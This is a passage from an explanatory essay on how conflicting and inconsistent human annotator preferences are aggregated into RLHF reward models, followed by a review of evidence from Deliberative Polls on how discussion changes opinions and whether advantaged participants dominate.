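Some groups answer less consistently than others, at least on some topics. When most of a group favours one option, more people can slip away from it than towards it, so random slips pull the group's total towards an even split, and recruiting more annotators doesn't cancel this out. Whether this pull changes the outcome depends on how the developer combines the answers.

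### From comparisons to scores

The standard reward model uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Every response *y* to a prompt has a score *r*(*y*), and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers *y* to another response *z* is

*σ*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. To fit the model, the developer finds the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

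When annotators disagree, fitting the model settles the disagreement, in the ideal case by ranking responses as the Borda count would. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen competitor. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) stated this result for AI training, treating an annotator's identity as hidden information that the model averages over.

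Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. At the best fit, every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise raising the score of a response with too few predicted wins, or lowering the score of one with too many, would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score in the same way for every response, since all are compared with the same competitors, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher fitted score.

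The ideal case requires unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for each response. Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where such a model ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. That changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Suppose a chatbot could praise the woman's angry message, suggest a gentler version or lecture her. Of the annotators, 60% rank praise first, the gentler version second and the lecture last. The other 40% rank the gentler version first, the lecture second and praise last.

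| Reply | Against praise | Against gentler version | Against lecture | Borda score | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| Gentler version | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Lecture | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The gentler version wins under Borda and praise wins under Copeland, so the choice of aggregation rule, which looks like routine data cleaning, determines what the chatbot learns.

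Unstable answers can change either ranking only when flip rates differ. If everyone has the same flip rate, all the win rates move towards 50% in proportion, and their order stays the same.

### A majority that loses the count

Let *p* be the share of a group that favours option Y on reflection, and *f* the group's flip rate. Those who favour Y say so with probability 1 − *f*, and those who favour X say Y by mistake with probability *f*. The observed share for Y is therefore

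*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*p*.

A flip rate of *f* multiplies the group's margin, the difference between its shares for Y and X, by 1 − 2*f*. The margin falls to 80% of its original size at a flip rate of 10%, and to zero at 50%.

Suppose group B makes up 60% of the annotators, and everyone in it favours Y on reflection but flips 30% of the time. Group A makes up the other 40%, and everyone in it favours X and flips 5% of the time. The raw count for Y is

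0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%.

The majority's considered preference loses, even though the developer has counted every answer once and nobody has changed their mind. Taking the majority answer of five randomly chosen annotators makes the problem worse, because only 39% of such panels would favour Y.

These flip rates are invented, but smaller differences between groups can matter too. In the US panel of the 1990s, the rough flip rates were 27% for the least politically knowledgeable fifth and 15% for the most knowledgeable fifth. With those rates, B's 60 to 40 majority would become a tie. Real groups are also rarely unanimous. If only 80% of each group held its group's view, Y would have 56% support in considered judgments but 46% in the raw count, using the invented flip rates.

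### Three remedies for the same numbers

Out of every 100 annotators, 42 members of B answer Y and 18 answer X, a lead of 24 for Y. In A, 38 answer X and 2 answer Y, a lead of 36 for X. A developer who distrusts the raw count could correct each group's total for its flip rate, give more weight to the more reliable answers, or drop the unreliable group. Each option multiplies the two leads by different amounts:

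| Method | B's lead for Y | A's lead for X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every answer once | 24 | 36 | X wins, 56% to 44% |
| Correct each group for its flip rate | 24 × 2.5 = 60 | 36 × 1.11 = 40 | Y wins, 60% to 40% |
| Use log-odds weights | 24 × 0.85 = 20 | 36 × 2.94 = 106 | X wins, 75% to 25% |
| Drop group B | 0 | 36 | X wins, 95% to 5% |

Correction reverses the shrinkage. Solving the earlier equation for *p* gives

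*p* = (observed share − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*).

For B this is (0.70 − 0.30)/0.40, or 100%, and for A it is (0.05 − 0.05)/0.90, or 0%. Combining the two groups restores Y's 60%. The correction multiplies the noisier group's lead by a larger factor, so that each person's judgment counts equally in both groups.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this correction to a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For each comparison, they count the annotator's answer slightly more than once and subtract a little for the opposite answer, so that on average the training signal is the same as it would be without flips. When they added random flips to existing data, their method performed better than the standard one.

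But they assume that the whole dataset has one known flip rate. In the example, the average flip rate is 20%, and correcting the total with it gives (0.44 − 0.20)/0.60 = 40%. This puts Y further behind, because a single correction widens any lead and never reverses it. The developer has to measure each group's flip rate separately.

To do so, the developer can ask some members of each group the same question twice. Their two answers differ if exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability

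*d* = 2*f*(1 − *f*).

The disagreement rate *d* is 42% for B and 9.5% for A. We can calculate the flip rate *f* from *d*, because 1 − 2*f* is the square root of 1 − 2*d*. When *d* is 42%, 1 − 2*f* is 0.4, so the flip rate is 30%. This works only if the two slips are independent. For example, people who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem steadier than they are.

The correction also assumes that everyone in the group flips equally often. Suppose half of B flip 10% of the time and the other half answer at random. Their average flip rate is still 30%, but they disagree with themselves only 34% of the time, so the developer would estimate a flip rate of 22% and get a corrected total of 51% for Y. No total is obviously right here, because those who answer at random may have no judgment to restore.

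Correction also makes sampling error 2.5 times as large, because it divides by 0.4. Because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of answers, B would have to give about six times as many answers (2.5²) to match the precision of a group that never slips. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on their method's error that also grows with 1/(1 − 2*f*).

A single flip rate may be too simple even for one person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that an annotator can be highly reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human comparisons in the widely used HH-RLHF dataset are noisy, and argues that the noise depends on the individual comparison. A developer might therefore need a flip rate for each group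 on each kind of question.

### Weighting people by how often they are right

Log-odds weights come from a different problem. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush considered people who have identical objectives but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. If each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the group is most often right when each vote has the weight

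ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A vote for Y from someone who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of Y over X by 7/3. A vote for X from someone who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of X over Y by 19. If the votes are independent, their ratios can be multiplied together, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the weights are ln(7/3), or 0.85, and ln(19), or 2.94.

Weighting votes by reliability works well on factual questions. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) imagine a committee with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the best members decide alone. Suitable weights raise this to 92.7% by letting the two best members decide when they agree and a majority of the other three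 decide when they don't.

In the example with groups A and B, log-odds weights increase X's lead. This would be correct if X and Y were answers to a factual question, because 40 people who are each right 95% of the time would hardly ever favour the wrong answer so heavily. But the developer knows only how often people's answers match their own judgments (1 − *f*), not how often they match an answer that is right for everyone (*p*), so it is a mistake to use 1 − *f* as *p*.

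Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no correct answer exists, we could treat whatever a majority of an infinitely large population would choose as correct. That makes things worse here, because with these flip rates the raw majority would choose X, and members of B would be "right" only 30% of the time. Their log-odds weight would be −0.85, so each of their votes for Y would count in favour of X.

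Estimating the weights is also risky. Someone who gets three out of three test questions right has an estimated *p* of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that no single rule is best for every combination of unknown abilities. For cases with few test answers, the paper analyses a more cautious weight, the estimated *p* minus one half. For A and B, this gives weights of 0.45 and 0.20, and X still wins with 69%.

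Dropping group B is the crudest remedy and, in this case, the most damaging, since everyone left favours X and the 5% for Y consists entirely of slips. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators can reverse majority verdicts about harm. This example shows how that can happen even when the people removed have clear judgments.

### Learning reliability from agreement

AI developers rarely have test questions about values, so some methods estimate annotators' reliability from the annotations themselves. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard approach in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each annotator has a characteristic pattern of errors. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority answers, and estimates each annotator's reliability from how often their answers match that guess. It then recalculates the likely true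 labels, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats the two steps until the results stabilize.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to language models. They estimate how likely each annotator is to choose the first response, the second or a tie, given each possible true preference. They then train on the inferred preferences, drop the inferred ties, and give less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. In a dataset with 227 annotators, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%, so many comparisons that had counted as a win for one response were dropped from training.

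The method mostly produced better results than ordinary majority labels. One language model's win rate on a benchmark of hard requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, although another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. But benchmarks of general quality are unlikely to show whether the method has discounted a group with different tastes. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each rating's position in the list as if it were a person. It is therefore unclear whose reliability they were measuring.

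Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and does not force a single correct answer, but the reliability scores still depend on agreement with it. Suppose groups A and B favour the same response in three-quarters of comparisons and opposite responses in the rest, with the same flip rates as before. When they disagree, the raw majority favours A's response, so a procedure that starts from majority answers will treat A's choice as the true one every time. Members of B will seem to be right 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. Their log-odds weight falls from 0.85 to 0.41 solely because their group disagrees with A.

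### Careless answers or mild preferences?

So far we have treated a flip as a mistake, but people may also switch between answers because they don't much care which one wins. In that case, raw counting may be less unfair to group B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person their own Bradley–Terry model. The chance that someone chooses Y over X is *σ*(*β*(*u*(Y) − *u*(X))), where *u* measures how much the person benefits from each response and *β* measures how strongly their choices depend on those benefits. People answer more consistently when their preference is stronger, so a developer could work out how strong each preference is from many repeated comparisons by the same person.

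On this reading, the log-odds of a person's own answers measure the strength of their preference. Each member of B favours Y with a strength of 0.85, and each member of A favours X with a strength of 2.94. Per 100 people, the totals are 51 for Y and 118 for X. Someone who wants the greatest total benefit should choose X, while someone who wants each considered judgment to count equally should choose Y. The same 30% flip rate can support either choice, depending on why people flip.

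Repeated answers cannot show which explanation is right, because they reveal only *β* multiplied by the difference in benefit. A careless person with a strong preference and a careful person with a weak one can give the same pattern of answers. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the same *β* for everyone. The kidney experiments suggest that some flips occur because people find the options nearly equal, but the survey evidence on older people suggests that others come from trouble with the question. A developer who treated every flip as a sign of indifference would discount people who cared a great deal but found the task confusing.

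Most annotation projects don't collect repeated answers. Halpern and colleagues compare a population in which everyone is indifferent between two responses with one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. If each person answers once, both populations produce a 50–50 result. Asking each person twice would distinguish them, since indifferent people would contradict themselves about half the time and people with strong preferences would rarely do so.

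To measure how costly this missing information can be, Gölz and colleagues calculate each method's distortion: the highest average benefit any model could provide, divided by the average benefit the method's model does provide, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(*β*/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ).

With *β* at 5, someone with the strongest possible preference chooses their favourite 99.3% of the time, and the minimum distortion is about 2.5, which means that in the worst case people get about 40% of the benefit they could have had. For large *β*, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially with *β* when the model has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, has distortion close to the minimum. It trains a model to produce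 responses that people prefer at least as often as any rival model's. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit is lost with real annotators.

Weights could also depend on what a model's behaviour does to people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on everyone as picking an annotator at random for each request and following that person's choice. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore sets the weights, even if unintentionally.

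Wojtowicz and colleagues propose choosing the model with the greatest total benefit among those that leave nobody below a set minimum. In effect, this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, they calculated that ordinary RLHF would leave some of them worse off than a model that chose at random. Setting a minimum prevented this but lowered the average benefit.

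This ties weight to harm instead of consistency, but unstable answers can still distort the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's preferences from their own choices. When those choices flip at random, the preferences look weaker, so any harm to an inconsistent person will look smaller than it is.

### Gaming a reliability score

If consistent annotators get more influence, people have a reason to fake consistency. An annotator could write down her answers and copy them when the questions are repeated, or follow a simple rule such as always choosing the shorter response. If the developer infers reliability from agreement with others, an annotator could vote with the expected majority on questions she doesn't care about to gain influence over the ones she does. Annotators who worry about being dropped from a paid project have a reason to do these things even if they don't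 care how the model turns out.

Correcting for flip rates creates the opposite incentive, because it magnifies the leads of groups whose answers look noisy. Suppose 70% of a group favour X and no one answers by mistake. If enough members deliberately change their second answers to produce a flip rate of 15%, and the developer uses that rate to correct the first answers, the group's estimated support for X rises to (0.70 − 0.15)/0.70, or 79%.

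Plain counting can also encourage strategic answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes this problem in Bradley–Terry reward learning when groups have different preferences. In the earlier example of the three replies, the 60% who liked praise best could pretend to prefer the lecture to the gentler version. The gentler version's Borda score would then fall from 70% to 40%, and praise would win.

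Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen person removes this incentive, as long as each person's chance of selection doesn't depend on their answers. Weighting people by consistency breaks that condition. A developer could instead try to estimate how much anyone could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) calls this gain regret and warns that computer searches for profitable lies can miss the best ones, so a system can look safe in training but fail when someone finds a better lie.

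### Steady answers that reflection would change

All of these methods detect instability from repeated quick answers or from differences between people's answers. Neither source can reveal a change that reflection would produce in the same direction across a whole group.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether a chatbot should tell upset users that they are in the right. Eighty say yes, and the same eighty say yes a week later. They then read the woman's exchange about her angry message, hear from her brother and talk it over, and only thirty still say yes. Nobody's answer changed between the first two rounds, so the flip rate estimated from them is zero. Correcting for flips would leave support at 80%, a filter for inconsistency would keep everyone, and log-odds weights based on consistency would be infinite.

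Another group might split 60 to 40 on the same question, contradict themselves often, and still split 60 to 40 on reflection once the developer has corrected for the slips. Repeating the question more often would make the estimates for both groups more precise, but it wouldn't show that only one group would change its mind on reflection.

People can also give steady answers that differ because they understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of some annotators taking "helpful" to mean informative and others taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently, so a test that asks the same question twice would not detect the difference. A developer can find it by asking people how they understood the question.

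## What does a deliberative poll change, for whom, and for how long?

An ordinary poll measures what the public thinks, even if people have given the question little thought. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll to estimate what the same public would think if it knew more, had heard the other side, and took the question seriously. This requires giving people the information and arguments and then asking them again.

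Organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite the respondents to an event, often paying them and covering their travel so that it attracts more than enthusiasts. Those who accept receive a briefing that sets out each proposal with arguments for and against it. At the event, which usually fills a weekend, organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A moderator makes sure competing arguments are heard, but nobody asks the group to vote or to agree. The groups draw up questions, then meet together to put them to experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, participants privately answer the original questionnaire again. In many polls, a control group also answers it twice, without the briefing or the discussion.

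In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) describe the first Deliberative Poll, which they designed. In April 1994, 301 people from across Britain spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. They talked in small groups for five and a half hours and questioned experts and MPs for another five. The participants closely resembled the people who took the first survey but stayed at home, although the participants knew somewhat more about law and politics.

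Their average answers changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. The table shows five of the 52, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest agreement:

| Statement | Average before | Average after | Participants who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts should send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% |
| Suspects should have a right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% |
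| A child's first burglary should bring only a warning | 3.24 | 3.60 | 63% |
| Death is the most appropriate sentence for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% |
| Courts should stop presuming that defendants are innocent | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% |

Participants also learned more about imprisonment in Britain. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell suspect that people who had wanted to lock up more criminals hesitated when they learned facts like these.

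The last column is harder to interpret. On the death penalty, 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time, but the average barely moved because the changes cancelled out. Some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons, while others may have wavered, as people do when asked the same question twice. This poll had no randomly assigned control group to show how many wavered.

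### How much of the change comes from deliberating?

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, had large control groups for two online Deliberative Polls, on the metaverse in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. They wanted to know whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If everyone moves two points towards a proposal, the person who liked it most still likes it most. But if some supporters develop doubts while some sceptics come round, the order changes. Goyal and colleagues call this opinion mixing and measure it with a statistic called Kendall's *τ*. They take every possible pair of participants and calculate

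*τ* = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap.

*τ* is 1 if nobody changed places and 0 if the second ranking is unrelated to the first. On a typical question in 2022, *τ* was 0.25 for the 6,342 participants and 0.30 for the 6,101 controls. This means about 62% of pairs of people kept their order among participants, compared with 65% among controls. In 2023, the figures were 66% and 69%.

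Deliberation has a small but very consistent effect. Participants' opinions mixed more than controls' on at least 93% of the questions in each poll. But more than a third of the control pairs swapped places in 2022, although these people had only answered a survey twice. Anyone who compares participants' answers before and after a discussion without a control group will therefore mistake a lot of ordinary fluctuation for reflection.

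Deliberation did not reliably produce agreement either. Controls' answers drew slightly closer together on nearly every question. Participants' answers spread further apart on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022, and on 4 of the 44 in 2023.

Shifts in the average are easier to attribute to deliberation, as long as there is a control group. David Sanders's *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (2012) analyses Europolis, which brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels in 2009 to discuss immigration and climate change. Between April and August, their average support for immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79 on a ten-point scale, while the 729 controls stayed at about 5.1. Participants' willingness to fight climate change at the economy's expense also rose, from 5.87 to 6.32. But the controls' willingness rose too, from 5.56 to 5.80, so something other than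 the event may account for about half of the participants' change.

Much of the change in participants' views on climate came before the discussions began. Their average had already reached 6.29 when they arrived, and it rose to 6.65 by the end of the event. Reading the briefing, or just expecting to have to discuss the subject with strangers, may change views about as much as the discussion does. Nobody interviewed the control group when participants arrived, so it is also possible that everyone's views were shifting that spring.

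Sanders tested several explanations for why participants changed their views. One was that the event had attracted people who were easily persuaded, but weighting the sample to resemble the controls made no difference to the results. The others were that participants had learned more facts, had better group discussions, drifted towards their group's average, or found the experts, politicians, documents or informal chats helpful. He estimated 72 separate effects for these explanations, and four were in the expected direction and statistically significant or nearly so, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

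In Manchester, by contrast, knowledge did seem to matter. On four of five groups of questions, people who got every factual question right at the end of the weekend had moved further in the direction of the whole sample than people who got none right, by 7% to 10% of the scale. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell treat knowledge at the end as a sign of learning, because someone who starts with a perfect score cannot improve on it. But it also reflects what people knew when they arrived, so the result could mean that people who were already well informed changed most, as they did when Gilens gave people specific facts about crime and foreign aid. Sanders instead used the rise in each person's score and found no consistent link with opinion change. Deliberative Polls fairly clearly change opinions, but whether learning causes the change is much less clear.

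### Closer to what?

Even proof that people had learned a great deal would not show that their new opinions suited them better. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, take it as an axiom that a person's full-consideration attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and thought, is the one that best fits their own values and interests. If *A* is someone's present attitude to a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and *A*\* is their full-consideration attitude, then the present one has an "appropriateness" of

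1 − |*A* − *A*\*|.

Suppose a man's support for longer prison sentences falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over a weekend. If his full-consideration attitude, *A*\*, is 0.3, he has moved closer to it, and the appropriateness of his view has risen from 0.7 to 0.9. If *A*\* is 0.8, he has moved away from it, and the appropriateness has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. The organisers see the same two answers in both cases. As Luskin, Sood and colleagues accept, nobody ever knows *A*\*, so no poll can confirm that it has moved people towards *A*\*.

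The evidence on whether participants weigh the merits or simply conform is indirect. If people changed their views mainly to fit in, groups should become more uniform and more extreme, and should drift towards the views of their higher-status members. If people were weighing the merits, there would be no particular reason to expect these changes. In data from 21 Deliberative Polls, Luskin, Sood and colleagues found that 59.5% of groups became more uniform on a given issue, but only slightly, and that slightly fewer than half became more extreme. This is good evidence against simple conformity. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because people whose answers merely wavered would also show little or no tendency in either direction. The main reason to think participants end up nearer to the views they would hold after full consideration is still that the event gave them balanced information,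 mixed company and time to think.

### How long do the new opinions last?

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion about the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed them and a control group of 844 people until after the 2020 presidential election.

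Participants rated 47 proposals, and on 26, large numbers of Democrats and Republicans started at opposite extremes. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages had moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. Republicans moved by as much as 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, and Democrats moved by as much on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed.

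Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the 26 proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. They put the same questions to participants again in July 2020:

| Policy area | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
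| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Less than a third of the shift on immigration remained, and about a sixth or less of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Opinions on health care barely reverted, but the pandemic, which had begun by then, may have affected them. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with controls over the same ten months, the poll appeared to have had no lasting effect on policy views.

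Other effects did last. Ten months later, participants were more likely than controls to think their political opinions were worth listening to and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. That knowledge had not improved during the weekend, so they must have picked it up afterwards. They also followed the election campaign more closely. In October 2020, about 91% of participants and 86% of controls said they intended to vote. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening.

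Participants and controls also differed in how they planned to vote. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points among controls. Some of this difference probably existed from the start, because participants were already somewhat more liberal and better educated, and fewer of them were Republicans. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues predicted participants' votes using a model built from the controls' backgrounds and initial opinions. The model worked well for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started slightly left of centre, especially those without a college degree. The weekend may therefore have changed some votes, but the researchers estimated that people moving left during the weekend added only about two percentage points to Biden's support, far too little to explain the gap.

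A later event in the same series, America in One Room: Democratic Reform, had a more durable effect on opinions. More than 500 people discussed the rules for elections online, for about 12 hours in total. The parties stayed far apart on the Electoral College, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, but came closer together on voting rights and access to the ballot. About three months later, the organisers surveyed participants and controls again. These are some of the results in their summary of the follow-up, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*:

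| Position | Support before | End of the event | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the vote to people with felony convictions on their release | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Don't let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls and the count | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57% | 64% | 64% |
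| Make each state's chief election officer non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% |

Participants kept roughly half of the larger shifts and all of the two smallest. The summary covers only policy changes that were still significant compared with the control group, so it leaves out any that had faded completely. The two events also differed in too many ways for us to say why one set of opinions lasted better. One follow-up came after three months and the other after ten. Few people hear much about ballot audits in everyday life, whereas the participants in Dallas went home to a bitter presidential campaign that was partly about the issues they had discussed. In Europolis, most of the change was still there in August, and support for immigration had risen a little further.

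A considered judgment may not be stable. The Dallas participants' average answer about the economy was 4.26 in September 2019, 4.79 after the weekend's briefing and discussion, and 4.34 in July 2020. If a developer had asked them only in September and July, their opinions would have looked settled. If it had known all three averages and trusted the two that were close, it would have discarded the one that reflected their considered judgment.

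Fishkin and colleagues argue that reversion doesn't matter when the purpose is to consult the public, because organisers want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. They expect memories to fade once participants return to their usual friends and news. Their argument seems right if people have simply forgotten why they changed their minds. But participants might also have heard better arguments since, or the weekend's friendly atmosphere might have shifted their views more than the arguments did. In either case, the later answer deserves more trust. Repeating the briefing in July 2020 before asking the questions again would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

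The difference matters more for an AI model than for a single public decision. People may use the model for months after they have gone back to their old opinions, and could reasonably complain that it follows a view they held for one weekend. The developer could reply that people would hold that view again if they remembered the reasons for it, but would have to check whether this is true.

### Do the advantaged win the argument?

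In the 1990s, several political theorists objected that discussion among unequal people favours those who already have an advantage. Nancy Fraser pointed out that the accepted style of public debate was itself a marker of status. Iris Marion Young argued that the norms of deliberation reward formal and general speech, which comes more easily to some groups. Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), added that some people are better than others at putting their case in the approved way. If they are right, what looks like everyone's considered judgment may partly be the first reaction of the most confident people in the room. A developer who relied on that judgment would then give some people more influence than others while believing that it was counting each person's better judgment.

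Luskin, Sood and colleagues ran the largest test of this so far. Two of the researchers have a stake in the result, since Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll and Luskin helped to design the first one. Their 21 polls took place in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The 5,736 participants discussed 139 policy issues in 372 small groups, which produced 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue.

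They defined domination as movement of the whole group's average towards the view that its advantaged members held at the start. In symbols, it is

*D* = (group average after − group average before) × *R*,

where *R* is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. They calculated *D* separately for men, for people with more education than that poll's median participant, for people with higher incomes, and for people with all three advantages. Whichever they used, groups moved towards the advantaged members' initial view in fewer than half of the cases, between 44.7% and 48.5%. The average movement was tiny, never more than 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

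*D* shows where the group's opinion went, but not how it got there. If a group's five men start with an average of 0.7 on some issue and its five women start with an average of 0.5, the group's starting average is 0.6.

| What happens in the discussion | Men end at | Women end at | Group ends at | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The women adopt the men's view | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.10 |
| Both sides meet halfway | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
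| New facts lower everyone's support by 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| The same facts come up, but the women also defer to the men | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.10 |

In the last row, the women gave way to the men completely, but *D* is negative because the facts moved the whole group in the opposite direction. The men could also have done all the talking in any of the four cases. Luskin, Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they are studying the final effect on the group's attitudes and that unequal participation is a separate matter, though it presumably affects *D*.

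An average across many issues can also hide large differences between them. In Manchester, all 20 groups became more extreme on the social causes of crime and none did on police powers, but the average across five subjects was an unremarkable 46%. Movement towards the advantaged could vary in the same way. If people with more education start out less keen on prison, and the briefing makes everyone less keen on it, nearly every group will move towards its better-educated members on that subject, whether or not anyone defers to them. On another subject, nearly every group may move away from them.

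Luskin, Sood and colleagues also report that advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, with the advantaged moving slightly further. That is encouraging, but some of this movement would happen without any discussion. In a group of a dozen people, part of the initial gap between, for example, the men's average and the women's is due to chance, and such gaps tend to shrink when people answer again.

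### Who talks, and whom do people believe?

Studies of the discussions themselves give critics of deliberation more support. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker varied how many women were in each group and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously. Overall, women spoke much less than men and carried less authority. The gap disappeared when women were a large majority in groups that decided by majority vote. It also disappeared when there were few women but the group had to be unanimous, since a lone woman is harder to ignore when the others need her agreement. These groups had no moderator and had to reach a decision, so the results do not transfer directly to Deliberative Polls, but they show that the rules of a discussion can affect who is heard.

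People who talk more than others can sway a group even if nobody sets out to defer to them. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from a 2021 Deliberative Poll of young Americans by whether the speaker supported the proposal. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal ended up more in favour of it. On average, 28% of a group's members said nothing about a given proposal, and their opinions also followed the support that others expressed, though somewhat less closely. If one kind of person does most of the talking, the quiet members may well end up closer to that person's view. But the briefing may already have changed people's minds, and what they said in the group may merely have reflected this.

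The link between spoken support and later opinion was stronger in groups whose members gave better justifications, which Goyal and colleagues define as backing up points with examples or anecdotes. New ideas made no detectable difference. This is a small point in deliberation's favour, because anecdotes are not the formal, general speech that Young thought discussion rewards, and people with little schooling can tell them as well as anyone.

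Luskin, Sood and colleagues did not include race among their forms of advantage, and other research gives some cause for concern about it. Karpowitz and colleagues reported in 2024 that jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than white jurors during deliberation, and that this affected verdicts. A juror who changes sides may have heard a good argument or may have given in, and we can't tell which from a count of changes. But if the arguments were equally good on all sides, we would expect white jurors to change their minds about as often.

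Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, studied people who read the results of a deliberation without taking part. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon, about two dozen voters spend several days examining a ballot measure and write a one-page guide for everyone else. The researchers combined experiments on 13 guides, with 10,872 respondents. Reading a guide improved everyone's factual knowledge, but slightly less for Asian, Black and Hispanic voters than for white voters. The share of confident, correct answers rose by about 10 percentage points among white readers and 7 among Hispanic readers. The researchers found no such difference by gender or education.

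The study found no explanation for the difference by race. Non-white readers didn't start out knowing less, and their lower faith in deliberation did not account for it. One possibility is that panels of 20 to 24 people in a mostly white state included only one or two members of each minority and wrote in a way that was less convincing to non-white readers. The gap is small and concerns knowledge, so it does not show that anyone formed worse opinions. But it suggests that the same balanced briefing may inform some groups more than others, and a developer would need to check for this before treating everyone's answers after a briefing as equally considered.

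### Do some groups change their minds more?

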